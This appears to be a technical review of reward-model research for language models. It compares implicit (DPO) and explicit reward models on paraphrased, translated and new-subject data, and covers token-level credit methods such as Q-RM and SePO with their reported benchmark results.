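The similarity is the inner product of the representations of the text before each token. The coefficient ρ (rho) depends on the tokens themselves:

ρ = (1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − P(new token in the training context) − P(training token in the new context) + overlap

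The overlap measures how well the next-token predictions in the two contexts agree. It is the sum, over all tokens, of each token's probability in one context times its probability in the other. ρ is positive for identical tokens but can be negative for different ones, especially when each would be a likely choice in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

For example, suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and it answers in one word, which we treat as one token. Training uses a pair with "yes" chosen and "no" rejected. The overlap is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.3, so for "certainly" and the chosen "yes", ρ is 0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4. The table gives the effects on all four words, omitting the step size and similarity because they are the same for each.

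| Word | Probability | Effect of rewarding "yes" | Effect of penalising "no" | Net effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| certainly | 0.3 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| no | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Rewarding "yes" pushes "certainly" down twice as much as "nope", because training lowers competing words in proportion to their probability. Penalising "no" reverses part of this drop, and both words end up losing the same amount. The implicit reward has learned that "yes" is better than "no", but not whether "certainly" is better than "nope".

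Razin and colleagues prove that this holds in general under three main assumptions: the representations are fixed, every training response is one token long, and both kinds of reward model can fit the training pairs perfectly. The implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses is then exactly 0.5, however long training lasts. The output layer has a separate row of weights for each token, and training on one-token responses changes only the rows for those tokens. The rows for two unseen tokens stay the same, so the tokens' probabilities relative to each other don't change.

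An explicit reward model uses one set of weights for all responses. As training continues, these weights approach the direction that separates the chosen representations from the rejected ones by the widest margin. The model eventually ranks a new pair correctly if this direction does. That could be true of all new pairs or very few, depending on how the language model arranges its representations.

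The assumption of fixed representations matters a lot because ordinary training also changes the lower layers, which all tokens share. Training on "yes" can therefore affect the reward for "certainly". Razin and colleagues acknowledge that these changes add terms to their formulas that are hard to interpret. New prompts are less of a problem than new words. Razin and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Im and Li, which shows under similar conditions that implicit rewards can generalise well to unseen prompts if the responses stay the same.

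### Paraphrases and translations

Razin and colleagues first tested the prediction on a very simple task, this time training all the layers. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The training data used only four chosen responses, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones, such as "Considering the statement, I say no". After training on 80 prompts, both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. The researchers then switched to paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models' accuracy stayed at 1, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 0.02.

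An accuracy of 0.02 is far worse than guessing. The theorem predicts a tie, but only for one-token responses. Here the chosen and rejected responses also begin differently. This probably stops the two effects on synonyms from cancelling, so paraphrases of chosen responses lose reward and paraphrases of rejected ones gain it. With so few phrases and 50 passes through the data, memorising the wording was an easy solution, but the explicit models could have memorised it too and still generalised.

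In the next experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on realistic chat data, using 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the responses in 200 test pairs with as little overlap in wording as possible, and separately translated them into French and Spanish. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning. The table also includes mathematics and code tests from RewardBench and RewardMATH.

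| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| **Average, new wording** | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 |
| **Average, new subjects** | 0.621 | 0.720 |

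The explicit models were more accurate than the implicit ones on every version of the chat data. Their lead was almost the same on the paraphrases (10.8 points) as on the original pairs (10.6), and it was smaller in French (2.9) and Spanish (5.0). On new wording, the explicit models kept about 65% of their advantage over chance, and the implicit ones kept about 70%. So in this experiment, rewording didn't reduce the implicit models' accuracy more than the explicit models'.

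Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test pairs already test new wording, since they resemble the training pairs in structure but contain different sentences. That would explain the large gap on the original pairs, but not why the gap narrows in French, which shares far fewer tokens with the English training data. However, there is less room for a gap when both accuracies are close to 0.5.

It's also odd that Lin and colleagues found almost no gap on familiar data. The amount of training may explain this. They used about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs and one or two passes, whereas Razin and colleagues used 2,000 pairs and five passes, until both kinds of model ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. With so few pairs, many of the words that matter in a test will have played little part in training. If so, more varied data should reduce the implicit reward's disadvantage.

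The contrast was much sharper after training on mathematics. Razin and colleagues trained on 1,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions from RewardMATH, and both kinds of model were about 97% accurate on held-out pairs. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit models were 98.8% accurate and the implicit ones 51.5%, which is close to chance. They class the move from RewardMATH to RewardBench as a change in wording because the subject is the same, but the two collections were built separately and probably differ in other ways too.

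### New subjects

After chat training, the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit models on mathematics and code, averaging 0.720 against 0.621. It led by 22 points on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and 8 on its code, but the two were level on RewardMATH. Dependence on exact tokens can explain why the explicit models lost their lead on new subjects, but not why they fell behind, and Razin and colleagues do not answer that question.

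After training on RewardMATH, the implicit reward again did better on code (0.740 against 0.604). On chat, both kinds of model scored slightly below 0.5 in every version of the test. A reward model trained only to recognise correct mathematics evidently can't predict which chat response people would prefer, however it computes its score.

Lin and colleagues' results on RewardBench show that this is unsettled. The table gives Gemma-2B's accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and code, after training on each dataset.

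| Training data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 83.0% | 71.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 70.3% | 65.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.0% | 73.6% |

Lin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and got the opposite result from Razin and colleagues on the same kind of test. Razin and colleagues also tried other learning rates and values of β on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found the same pattern, so those settings probably don't explain the disagreement, but the number of training pairs might. Neither kind of reward model is reliably better on new subjects, so a developer would have to test the specific model on the specific subject.

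### Is the problem that generating is harder than judging?

Another explanation for the implicit reward's weakness is that the model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, because raising a response's reward also raises its probability. Writing a correct proof, for example, is usually harder than checking one. If the model had to learn the harder task, we would expect it to need more data or make more mistakes.

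Razin and colleagues show that the argument doesn't work, because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes a correct solution once in a billion attempts, and training doubles the probability of every correct solution while leaving the wrong ones almost unchanged. Every correct solution now scores about β × log 2 higher than every wrong one, so the ranking is perfect, but the model still needs about half a billion attempts to find a correct solution. In general, a reward gap of δ between correct and wrong responses need not make correct responses more than exp(δ/β) times as probable as they were under the reference model.

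This proves that such a model can exist but doesn't show that training will find it. Razin and colleagues tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in large networks. Each prompt described a network of ten points and came with one valid and one invalid route as responses. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%. The model behind the implicit reward generated no valid routes when asked to produce them.

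The implicit reward can therefore score routes accurately even when the model cannot generate correct ones. The task also fits the token-based explanation, because right and wrong routes contain the same ten numbers in different orders, in both training and the test. The test therefore has no new vocabulary for the implicit reward to score incorrectly.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, defend a version of the generation argument, but they use it to explain why policies trained with a separate reward model tend to be better than policies trained directly with DPO. In theory there should be no difference, because the reward model learns from the same pairs and having the policy write more responses adds no information about what people prefer. They prove that the two methods lead to the same policies if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and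 the policy can express the same reward functions.

A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports a clear difference in practice between ordinary and online DPO. It compares them on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as judge. Ordinary DPO won 49.7% of comparisons with human-written summaries, and 52.2% with twice as much training. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 new summaries for each post, and an explicit reward model chose the best and worst for DPO. The win rate rose to 56.1% when training started from the supervised model and to 59.3% when it started from the DPO policy. The reward model had learned from the same preference pairs as DPO, so neither method used extra human labels.

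Swamy and colleagues suggest that a simple reward model is easier to learn from limited data than a good policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward model, which is a much smaller set than the set of all policies.

Razin and colleagues accept that this may explain why the policies differ, but deny that it explains the difference in ranking accuracy. The distinction is reasonable, since the Hamiltonian-cycle model was excellent at judging answers even though it was useless at generating them. But the evidence for it is one artificial task and a theorem about what is possible, and neither measures how much data an implicit reward needs on ordinary text. The influence could also run in the other direction, since Razin and colleagues suggest that DPO policies may be worse partly because they rely too heavily on exact tokens.

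### Testing whether scoring every token is to blame

The explicit models in these experiments use only the representation at the end of a response, whereas the implicit reward adds up a term for every token. Representations from the middle of a response might be misleading because they don't yet reflect its full meaning. If that caused the implicit reward's weakness, it would be a problem for every token-level reward model, including the explicit ones that Yang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues trained.

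Razin and colleagues tested this with an explicit reward model that applies its output layer to the average of the representations at all the response's tokens. Because the layer is linear, the result is the same as scoring every token and then averaging:

u · (average of h over all tokens) = average of (u · h at each token)

Here u is the output layer's weights, so the control is an explicit token-level reward model that averages its token scores, the rule that worked best for Yang and colleagues in summarisation. After training on UltraFeedback, it behaved much like the ordinary explicit model, with higher accuracy than the implicit reward on new wording but not on new subjects. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't change this pattern either.

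The weakness therefore seems to come from basing the score on the probabilities of the response's own tokens. Razin and colleagues' comparison with a generative reward model supports this. That model is asked whether the answer in a response is correct, and its score is the probability it gives to the word "Yes", however the response is worded. On reworded chat responses its accuracy was 0.666, almost the same as the explicit models' 0.665. After it was trained on RewardMATH, its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs was 0.918, compared with 0.515 for the implicit reward.

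The evidence from the averaging control is limited because it covers only one 8-billion-parameter model and one training dataset. Razin and colleagues also point out that intermediate representations could be harmful in tasks where the last token can reverse the meaning of a response.

### Whole-response rankings and token credit

These accuracy figures depend only on total scores, so they don't measure token credit. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in models trained on labels that mark answers as right or wrong. These models are trained to score whole responses but are then used to score unfinished ones.

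Incorrect rankings are more informative than correct ones about an implicit reward's token scores. These scores add up to the total reward, so if the reward ranks a paraphrased pair wrongly, some of them must be misleading. But the reward can rank a pair correctly while crediting the wrong tokens, as in the Canberra example.

A wrong total reward may also do little harm in practice, since most of RTO's benefit came from how the DPO model distributed credit across tokens. Razin and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust RTO's token scores on unfamiliar wording, but they don't show how much worse a policy trained on those scores would be. Even for ordinary reward models, ranking accuracy doesn't reliably predict training results.

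### Explicit reward models also lose accuracy

Explicit reward models, like implicit ones, can lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (May 2026) trained explicit reward models on one dataset and tested them on others in the same category, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels was 79.3% accurate on held-out pairs from that dataset, but only 61.0% accurate on Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

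Part of that drop occurs because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict. The same Llama model reached only 72.6% when trained on it, so training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 11.7 points. The average loss across all pairs of datasets and two model families was 5.2 points. In the full results, it was about 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. In a few cases, training on a different dataset raised accuracy. Llama ranked 96.5% of the pairs in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset correctly when trained on the RAIL dataset, compared with 89.3% when trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

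The datasets differ in too many ways to separate the effects of new wording from those of new subjects. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the labels come from different people and models following different instructions. Le and colleagues also didn't test implicit rewards, so their figures can't be compared directly with those of Lin and colleagues or Razin and colleagues.

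If explicit reward models generalise through their internal representations, as Razin and colleagues' theory holds, training that distorts those representations should make the models less reliable on new data. As a remedy, Le and colleagues added a penalty for moving the representations away from those of the original language model, and tested it on 8-billion-parameter models that learned from a smaller model's imperfect labels. In models trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised Llama's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2% and on UltraFeedback from 68.7% to 71.8%. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 67.6% to 72.1%, but lowered it on Anthropic Helpful from 59.4% to 56.8%.

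## One recipe tried on mathematics, reading and chat

The averaging control that Razin, Lin and colleagues tested suggests that a token-level reward model depends less on exact words if it has its own output layer. They measured only how well the control ranked responses and never trained a policy on its token scores. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained policies on the token scores of a similar model, which they call Q-RM (Q-function reward model). They compared it with four other token-level reward models and a response-level one on mathematics, questions about a passage, and chat. Within each task, all the reward models had the same starting model, size and training data.

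### Two complaints about the implicit reward

The implicit reward comes from a network that also generates text. Chen and colleagues object that if this network is poorly trained, it can give a bad token a high probability, as in a confident wrong answer. But the implicit reward is the log of the ratio between a token's probability under this network and its probability under the reference model, so a token that is very probable under both scores close to zero. A confident mistake scores highly only if preference training made it more probable.

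They also object to the reference model, because dividing by its probabilities can produce outliers. Suppose training raises the probability of a line break from 0.02 to 0.40 and of a correct number from 0.60 to 0.95. Leaving out β, the line break scores log 20 ≈ 3.0 and the number only log 1.58 ≈ 0.46. The number could never score more than log(1 / 0.60) ≈ 0.51, because its probability can't exceed one.

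Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a right and a wrong answer to a question from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The amounts suggest a 5% discount on $140, which takes off $7 and leaves $133, but the wrong answer gives $135. The implicit reward gave large scores to line breaks in both answers but not to any of the three amounts. Q-RM gave a high score to the correct "0.05" and a low one to "$135". When two responses are compared, the scores for line breaks in one largely cancel those in the other, but a policy trained on these scores could learn to add unnecessary line breaks.

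The paper includes several more examples like this but doesn't report how often either model scores the decisive token correctly. The examples come from reward models built on Llama-2-70B-Chat, an older model than the one used for the main results. All the reward models were also trained for only one pass through the data. If Zhao and colleagues are right that high scores on line breaks occur early in DPO training, a longer run might have reduced the problem.

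### A separate model whose logits are the scores

Q-RM reads the text so far and one candidate token, and outputs a single number, the logit Z. In the derivation, the logits define a second policy, φ (phi), which only judges text and never writes any:

φ(token) = exp(Z(state, token)) / (sum of exp(Z) over every possible token)

As with DPO, the logarithm of the best policy's probabilities gives advantages: β × log φ\* = Q − V. Here the training goal has a bonus for randomness instead of a penalty for leaving the reference model, so no reference model is needed. In principle, one could fit φ to preference pairs by comparing each response's average log φ per token. Chen and colleagues use an average to avoid favouring long responses.

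The difficulty is the sum over every possible token. Q-RM takes one candidate at a time, so the sum would require a separate score for each of the more than 100,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, at every position. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues rewrite the formula using z, the highest logit at the position:

log φ(token) = Z − z − log(sum of exp(Z − z) over every possible token)

The last term is never below zero and never above the entropy of φ at that position. With two possible tokens and logits of 5 and 0, it is only 0.007, but with equal logits it is 0.69. Chen and colleagues assume that the best policy is almost certain of every token, so that its entropy is near zero, and drop the term. They also replace the difference in z between the two responses, together with a small term left over from averaging, by a constant γ (gamma). What remains is simple:

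P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(β × (average Z of chosen − average Z of rejected) − γ)

The experiments used β = 0.2 and γ = 2. With these values, the chosen response's average logit must be 10 higher than the rejected response's for the predicted probability to reach 0.5, and a lead of 20 gives 0.88. γ acts as a margin, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart after the model has ranked them correctly.

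As evidence for the assumption, Chen and colleagues report that Llama-2-70B-Chat's entropy averaged 0.078 on solutions from their GSM8K data, about the same as for a choice between two tokens when one has a probability of 98.5%. Such low entropy is plausible for arithmetic, where each step follows closely from the last, but chat leaves more freedom. In the responses that Yin and colleagues divided into segments, roughly one token in ten had an entropy above 1.75, which alone puts the average above 0.17. Even when the average is low, entropy can be high at the few positions where a solution could go either way, which is where credit matters most.

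### Are the scores really Q-values?

Q-RM gets its name from a claimed link between its logits and the Q-function. If Z contains the logits of the best policy, then β × Z differs from the Q-function only by a constant at each position. Chen and colleagues prove that, ignoring the factor β, a token's logit minus the average logit at its position equals its Q-value minus the average Q-value. The logits could therefore replace the Q-function when calculating advantages.

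The proof concerns the logits of the best policy, and the simplified loss doesn't guarantee that training finds them. The loss contains only the logits of tokens that appear in the two responses, so it doesn't compare a token with others that could have gone in the same place, as an advantage does. In the Canberra example, both responses have four tokens, and all three ways of assigning credit give averages of 0.30 and 0.05, so the loss is the same for all of them, including the one that credits the wrong city.

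Averaging may still help in practice. It raises the scores of all tokens in a chosen response equally and lowers those of all tokens in a rejected one. If the training data contains many right and wrong solutions to the same problem, a token's score probably comes to reflect how often solutions that are the same up to that token are right. This resembles a Q-function for the models that wrote the solutions, though not for the best policy. That would explain why the scores are useful even though the loss doesn't determine them.

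### How the scores enter training

The policy writes one response per prompt, and Q-RM scores each token. Chen and colleagues rescale the scores so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a batch of 3,072 responses. In REINFORCE, a token's rescaled score directly multiplies the update to its probability. In PPO, a second network, the critic, learns to predict the score at each position, and the update uses

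advantage = rescaled Z − drift penalty − critic's prediction

Suppose the logits in a batch have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4. A token with a logit of 14 has a rescaled score of 0.5, so REINFORCE makes it more probable. If the critic's estimate at that position is 1, then the advantage in PPO, ignoring the penalty, is −0.5, and PPO makes the token less probable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the underlying weakness, which is that Q-RM is trained on preference pairs to score one response above another, whereas REINFORCE treats those scores as absolute returns.

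They list the critic as another limitation, because it learns from the tokens the policy samples and not from the average under φ\*. This is probably less serious, because subtracting the critic's estimate, which depends only on the preceding text, doesn't change the average direction of a policy update.

Neither algorithm adds up the scores of later tokens, since a Q-value already includes everything to come, so misplaced credit would go uncorrected.

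### Mathematics

In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 policy with reward models built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3. Besides GSM8K, they used MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Nine Llama and Qwen models wrote 108 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers paired solutions that had the right final answer with solutions that didn't. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt (Pass@1).

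| Reward model | GSM8K, PPO | MATH, PPO | Average, PPO | Average, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 63.08 | 27.57 | 45.33 | 45.33 |
| Whole response | 66.26 | 27.22 | 46.74 | 48.58 |
| Attention weights (Chan and colleagues' method) | 65.75 | 27.69 | 46.72 | 45.81 |
| Implicit reward, DPO | 68.67 | 27.39 | 48.03 | 47.55 |
| Implicit reward, cross-entropy | 66.12 | 27.87 | 47.00 | 46.70 |
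| PGG-RM | 66.11 | 30.94 | 48.53 | 47.08 |
| Q-RM | 72.23 | 32.95 | 52.59 | 53.28 |

Q-RM clearly leads with both algorithms. Its advantage over PGG-RM is interesting because the two are so alike. Each is a separate network that scores every token and learns from averages. Unlike Q-RM, PGG-RM limits its scores to between 0 and 1, has no margin, and produces rewards rather than Q-values. None of the reported ablations shows which difference matters. Chen and colleagues also tuned β and γ for Q-RM, but used the settings recommended in the original papers for the other reward models.

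The whole-response baseline under PPO may be unfairly weak. The settings listed for PPO discount later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per token. If the baseline used this discount, a reward at the end of a solution would be multiplied by 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005 for a token fifty places before the end, so most of the solution would receive almost no feedback. Q-RM avoids the problem because it scores each token directly. The whole-response reward did better under REINFORCE, and better still (50.25) under RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that compares several responses to the same prompt. Q-RM leads the RLOO baseline by about 3 points.

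The starting policy is also surprisingly weak. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same Llama-3.2 model, before any further training, solves 48.0% of MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH. Chen and colleagues' policy started at 27.57% and reached 34.45% at best. The prompts and evaluation software differ, but a gap of 20 points suggests that something in Chen and colleagues' set-up suppressed the model's ability. If so, part of the improvement could come from the model recovering skills it already had.

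When a policy had 16 attempts at each problem, the gap between Q-RM and PGG-RM under PPO nearly disappeared, at 92.49% against 91.89% on GSM8K and 64.19% against 62.65% on MATH. RLOO reduced the share of MATH problems solved within 16 attempts from 55.48% to 47.44%. Q-RM, by contrast, improved single attempts without making the policy's answers less varied. Chen and colleagues' plots of token scores before and after PPO show that training made low-scoring tokens rarer without making high-scoring ones much more common, so the policy seems to have improved mostly by avoiding bad tokens.

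The paper's largest claims are about training speed. On GSM8K, PPO with Q-RM matched the accuracy of PPO with the whole-response reward after about one twelfth as many training samples. On MATH, it was about 11 times as efficient as PPO with a reward model trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled each step of a solution. It also reached a higher peak, 31.60% against 28.20%. However, the discount may have weakened the baseline in the GSM8K comparison. In the MATH comparison, the two reward models learned from solutions by different models, so the kind of label isn't the only difference. Both speedups are measured in samples. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) instead compares methods at equal numbers of tokens or equal training time, and reports losses and inconclusive results as well as gains.

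### Reading and chat

Chen and colleagues tested reading with QA-Feedback, a dataset of questions about passages. They trained on its 17,835 preference pairs rather than the errors that crowd workers had marked. Three reward models, for relevance, factuality and completeness, scored the final policies. PPO with Q-RM averaged 0.596, compared with 0.563 for the implicit reward, 0.561 for the whole-response reward, 0.551 for PGG-RM and 0.547 for the starting policy.

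Most of Q-RM's gain came from relevance, which rose from 0.440 to 0.551. Factuality rose only from 0.668 to 0.681, and several other methods scored higher on it. The reported standard errors of the averages, 0.04 to 0.08, are larger than most of the differences between methods. The scores may also be less reliable if the three reward models are the ones built for QA-Feedback, because those were trained on answers from a small T5 and were used here to score Llama's.

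For chat, they trained the reward models on 52,712 UltraFeedback pairs and tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2. Each cell gives the win rate, then the length-corrected win rate. The starting policy scored 21.60 and 22.40.

| Reward model | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 24.46 / 24.33 | 26.39 / 26.53 |
| Implicit reward, DPO | 25.64 / 25.76 | 24.28 / 24.51 |
| PGG-RM | 28.93 / 26.46 | 26.38 / 25.44 |
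| Q-RM | 27.24 / 26.05 | 29.34 / 27.07 |

PGG-RM beat Q-RM under PPO on both measures, which contradicts the claim in the abstract that Q-RM consistently outperforms every baseline. Q-RM with REINFORCE has the best results overall, but after the correction for length it leads the whole-response reward by only half a point. Q-RM's advantage is therefore large in mathematics but small in chat. This would be expected if the near-zero entropy assumption suits arithmetic better than conversation, though chat preferences are also noisier than right and wrong answers.

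### Less accurate reward models, better policies

Chen and colleagues also measured ranking accuracy on 787 pairs of right and wrong solutions to GSM8K test problems. Q-RM was less accurate than both the whole-response model and the implicit reward, yet it produced the best policy. It also came last of the three in all four sections of RewardBench. On reasoning, it ranked 82.2% of the pairs correctly, against 84.7% for the implicit reward and 87.2% for the whole-response model. On safety, the figures were 71.4%, 77.8% and 78.8%, in the same order.

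Their explanation is that a response-level model specialises in judging the response as a whole, whereas reinforcement learning requires information about which actions were good. This fits the results, but response-level models also show the same mismatch when compared with one another, so token-level credit can't be the only cause.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify another cause. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy learns slowly when the scores are too close together. If a reward model gives the policy's likely responses 0.50 and 0.51, it may rank them perfectly and still give the policy little to learn from. They prove that as the variance of the scores falls, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold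 drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long.

They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using a strong reward model to stand in for true human preferences. One of the reward models they trained with was this same model, with its scores squeezed closer together but kept in the same order. It was perfectly accurate but improved the policy more slowly than learned reward models, the best of which ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. After one pass of training, improvement correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on standard test pairs. A measure combining variance and accuracy did best, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate but unhelpful, so their exact size means little.

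It isn't clear whether this explains Q-RM's success. Rescaling gave all the reward models the same overall spread in a batch, but they could still differ in how well they separated responses to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues don't report this separation.

A larger experiment suggests that the mismatch is common. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the language model's improvement was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative, even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that should do no harm. For instance, an error on a response that the policy almost never generates has little effect. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help, because it stops the policy from settling on that response before finding a better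 one.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that benchmark scores can identify poor reward models, but PPO gives similar results with all the decent ones. It also finds that results drop significantly when the reward model and the policy have different base models or training prompts. Razin and colleagues likewise found that the best of four public reward models depended on the policy.

Ranking accuracy on unfamiliar data is therefore a valid test of whether a reward model's totals generalise, but it poorly predicts the quality of policies trained with that model. Likewise, Q-RM's good policies don't show that it can rank responses on new subjects, and its RewardBench scores suggest that it does this worse than its rivals.

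Accuracy still matters for other purposes. Razin and colleagues point out that accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit in long training runs, and that no reward model is better than a perfectly accurate one at picking the best of several finished responses. Q-RM's lower accuracy suggests that it would be worse at this. Chen and colleagues didn't test it, which they list as a limitation.

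### What Q-RM had to generalise to

Chen and colleagues trained a new Q-RM for each task, using 45,364 pairs for GSM8K, 94,941 for MATH, QA-Feedback pairs for reading, and UltraFeedback pairs for chat. The recipe worked on several subjects, but they did not use a Q-RM trained on one task to train a policy for another, even for tasks as similar as GSM8K and MATH.

The reward models didn't have to score responses to new prompts during reinforcement learning either. In every task, the policy was trained on the same prompts that had supplied the preference pairs. For the mathematics problems, Q-RM may have been trained on dozens of right and wrong solutions, so it could have recognised a wrong number partly from memory. The policies improved on test problems, which shows that what they learned was general, but Q-RM was not used in those tests.

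The responses were new to Q-RM, however, because the 3-billion-parameter policy wasn't one of the nine models that wrote the mathematics solutions, and its writing changed during training while Q-RM stayed fixed. Q-RM could therefore score text from an unfamiliar model, at least on familiar problems. It also did better than the whole-response and implicit rewards in further GSM8K experiments with policies of 1 and 7 billion parameters.

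The mathematics results also provide little evidence about human preferences, because the labels came from checking final answers. A developer who can check answers could reward the policy for correct ones directly, without a reward model to judge whole solutions. Chen and colleagues didn't include this approach in their comparison. Their versions of RLOO and GRPO learned from the response-level reward model's scores.

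A 70-billion-parameter reward model can also detect errors that a 3-billion-parameter policy would miss, so some of the benefit could come from transferring knowledge from a large model to a small one. To test this, Chen and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter Llama models as both reward model and policy, with REINFORCE. Q-RM again beat the whole-response and implicit rewards on GSM8K and MATH, so it doesn't need to be larger than the policy. The test didn't include PGG-RM, the most similar method. Chen and colleagues still recommend a large reward model because scoring single tokens is harder than scoring responses, and they list dependence on a strong starting model as a limitation.

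No independent replication of Q-RM appears to have been published by December 2026. Later methods often avoid training a token-level reward model. Wu, Tan and colleagues consider such models expensive and of uncertain reliability. They instead estimate how much an existing reward model's score would change if each token in turn were replaced with a blank token. Adding these estimates to GRPO raised the Llama-3.2 model's MATH-500 score from 56.8% to 62.6%. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) also derives token credit from an existing reward model, and compares its method with GRPO on chat, using the same starting models and number of samples.

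## Using one model's token scores to train another

Q-RM and RTO score the policy's own new responses. Token scores can also guide training on stored preference pairs, as in DPO. A scoring model scores each token in the chosen and rejected responses, and these scores determine how much the token counts when the policy learns from the pair. The scoring model does not have to score text that the policy has just written, and it can be much smaller than the policy.

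### Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens

Kailai Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind PGG-RM, present SePO in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*. They had GPT-4 score the tokens in 1,000 samples and found that 35.6% of the tokens in chosen chat responses accounted for 80% of the reward. If most tokens carry so little information about the preference, training on them may mainly add noise.

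SePO works in four steps:

1. A small model learns from ordinary chat data and becomes the reference model. A copy of it then trains on preference pairs with DPO and becomes the oracle.
2. Every token in the pairs gets the score log(π_oracle / π_ref), which is the implicit reward without β.
3. In each chosen response, SePO keeps the k% of tokens with the highest scores. In each rejected response, it keeps the k% with the lowest.
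4. The larger policy trains only on the tokens that remain.

The loss for the last step is

loss = −log σ(u(chosen) − u(rejected)), where u = γ × the average of log π over the tokens kept

Here π is the policy's probability and γ is a scaling constant. In the main experiments k was 30, so 60 tokens of a 200-token response counted equally and the other 140 didn't count. A score affects only whether its token is selected. Doubling all the scores in a response, or adding a constant to them, wouldn't change the selection, which helps when the oracle and the policy differ greatly in size.

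The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, then length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The oracle was a 1-billion-parameter Pythia for the Pythia policies and the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLLaMA for the others.

| Policy | Before training | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.3 / 3.8 | 5.7 / 5.7 | 5.2 / 5.8 | 6.3 / 7.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4.2 / 5.0 | 10.2 / 12.8 | 8.0 / 11.8 | 10.9 / 14.3 |
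| TinyLLaMA-Chat 1.1B | 1.6 / 1.3 | 2.2 / 2.0 | 2.6 / 1.3 | 4.1 / 3.6 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 4.6 / 5.4 | 8.5 / 7.8 | 9.6 / 13.6 | 10.3 / 14.4 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 12.0 / 8.4 | 13.5 / 13.7 | 14.7 / 16.4 | 15.5 / 17.5 |

SePO scored higher than the other methods on every benchmark, though often by less than a point. It did worse on the mathematics and coding questions in MT-Bench, winning only 40% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on scattered tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning.

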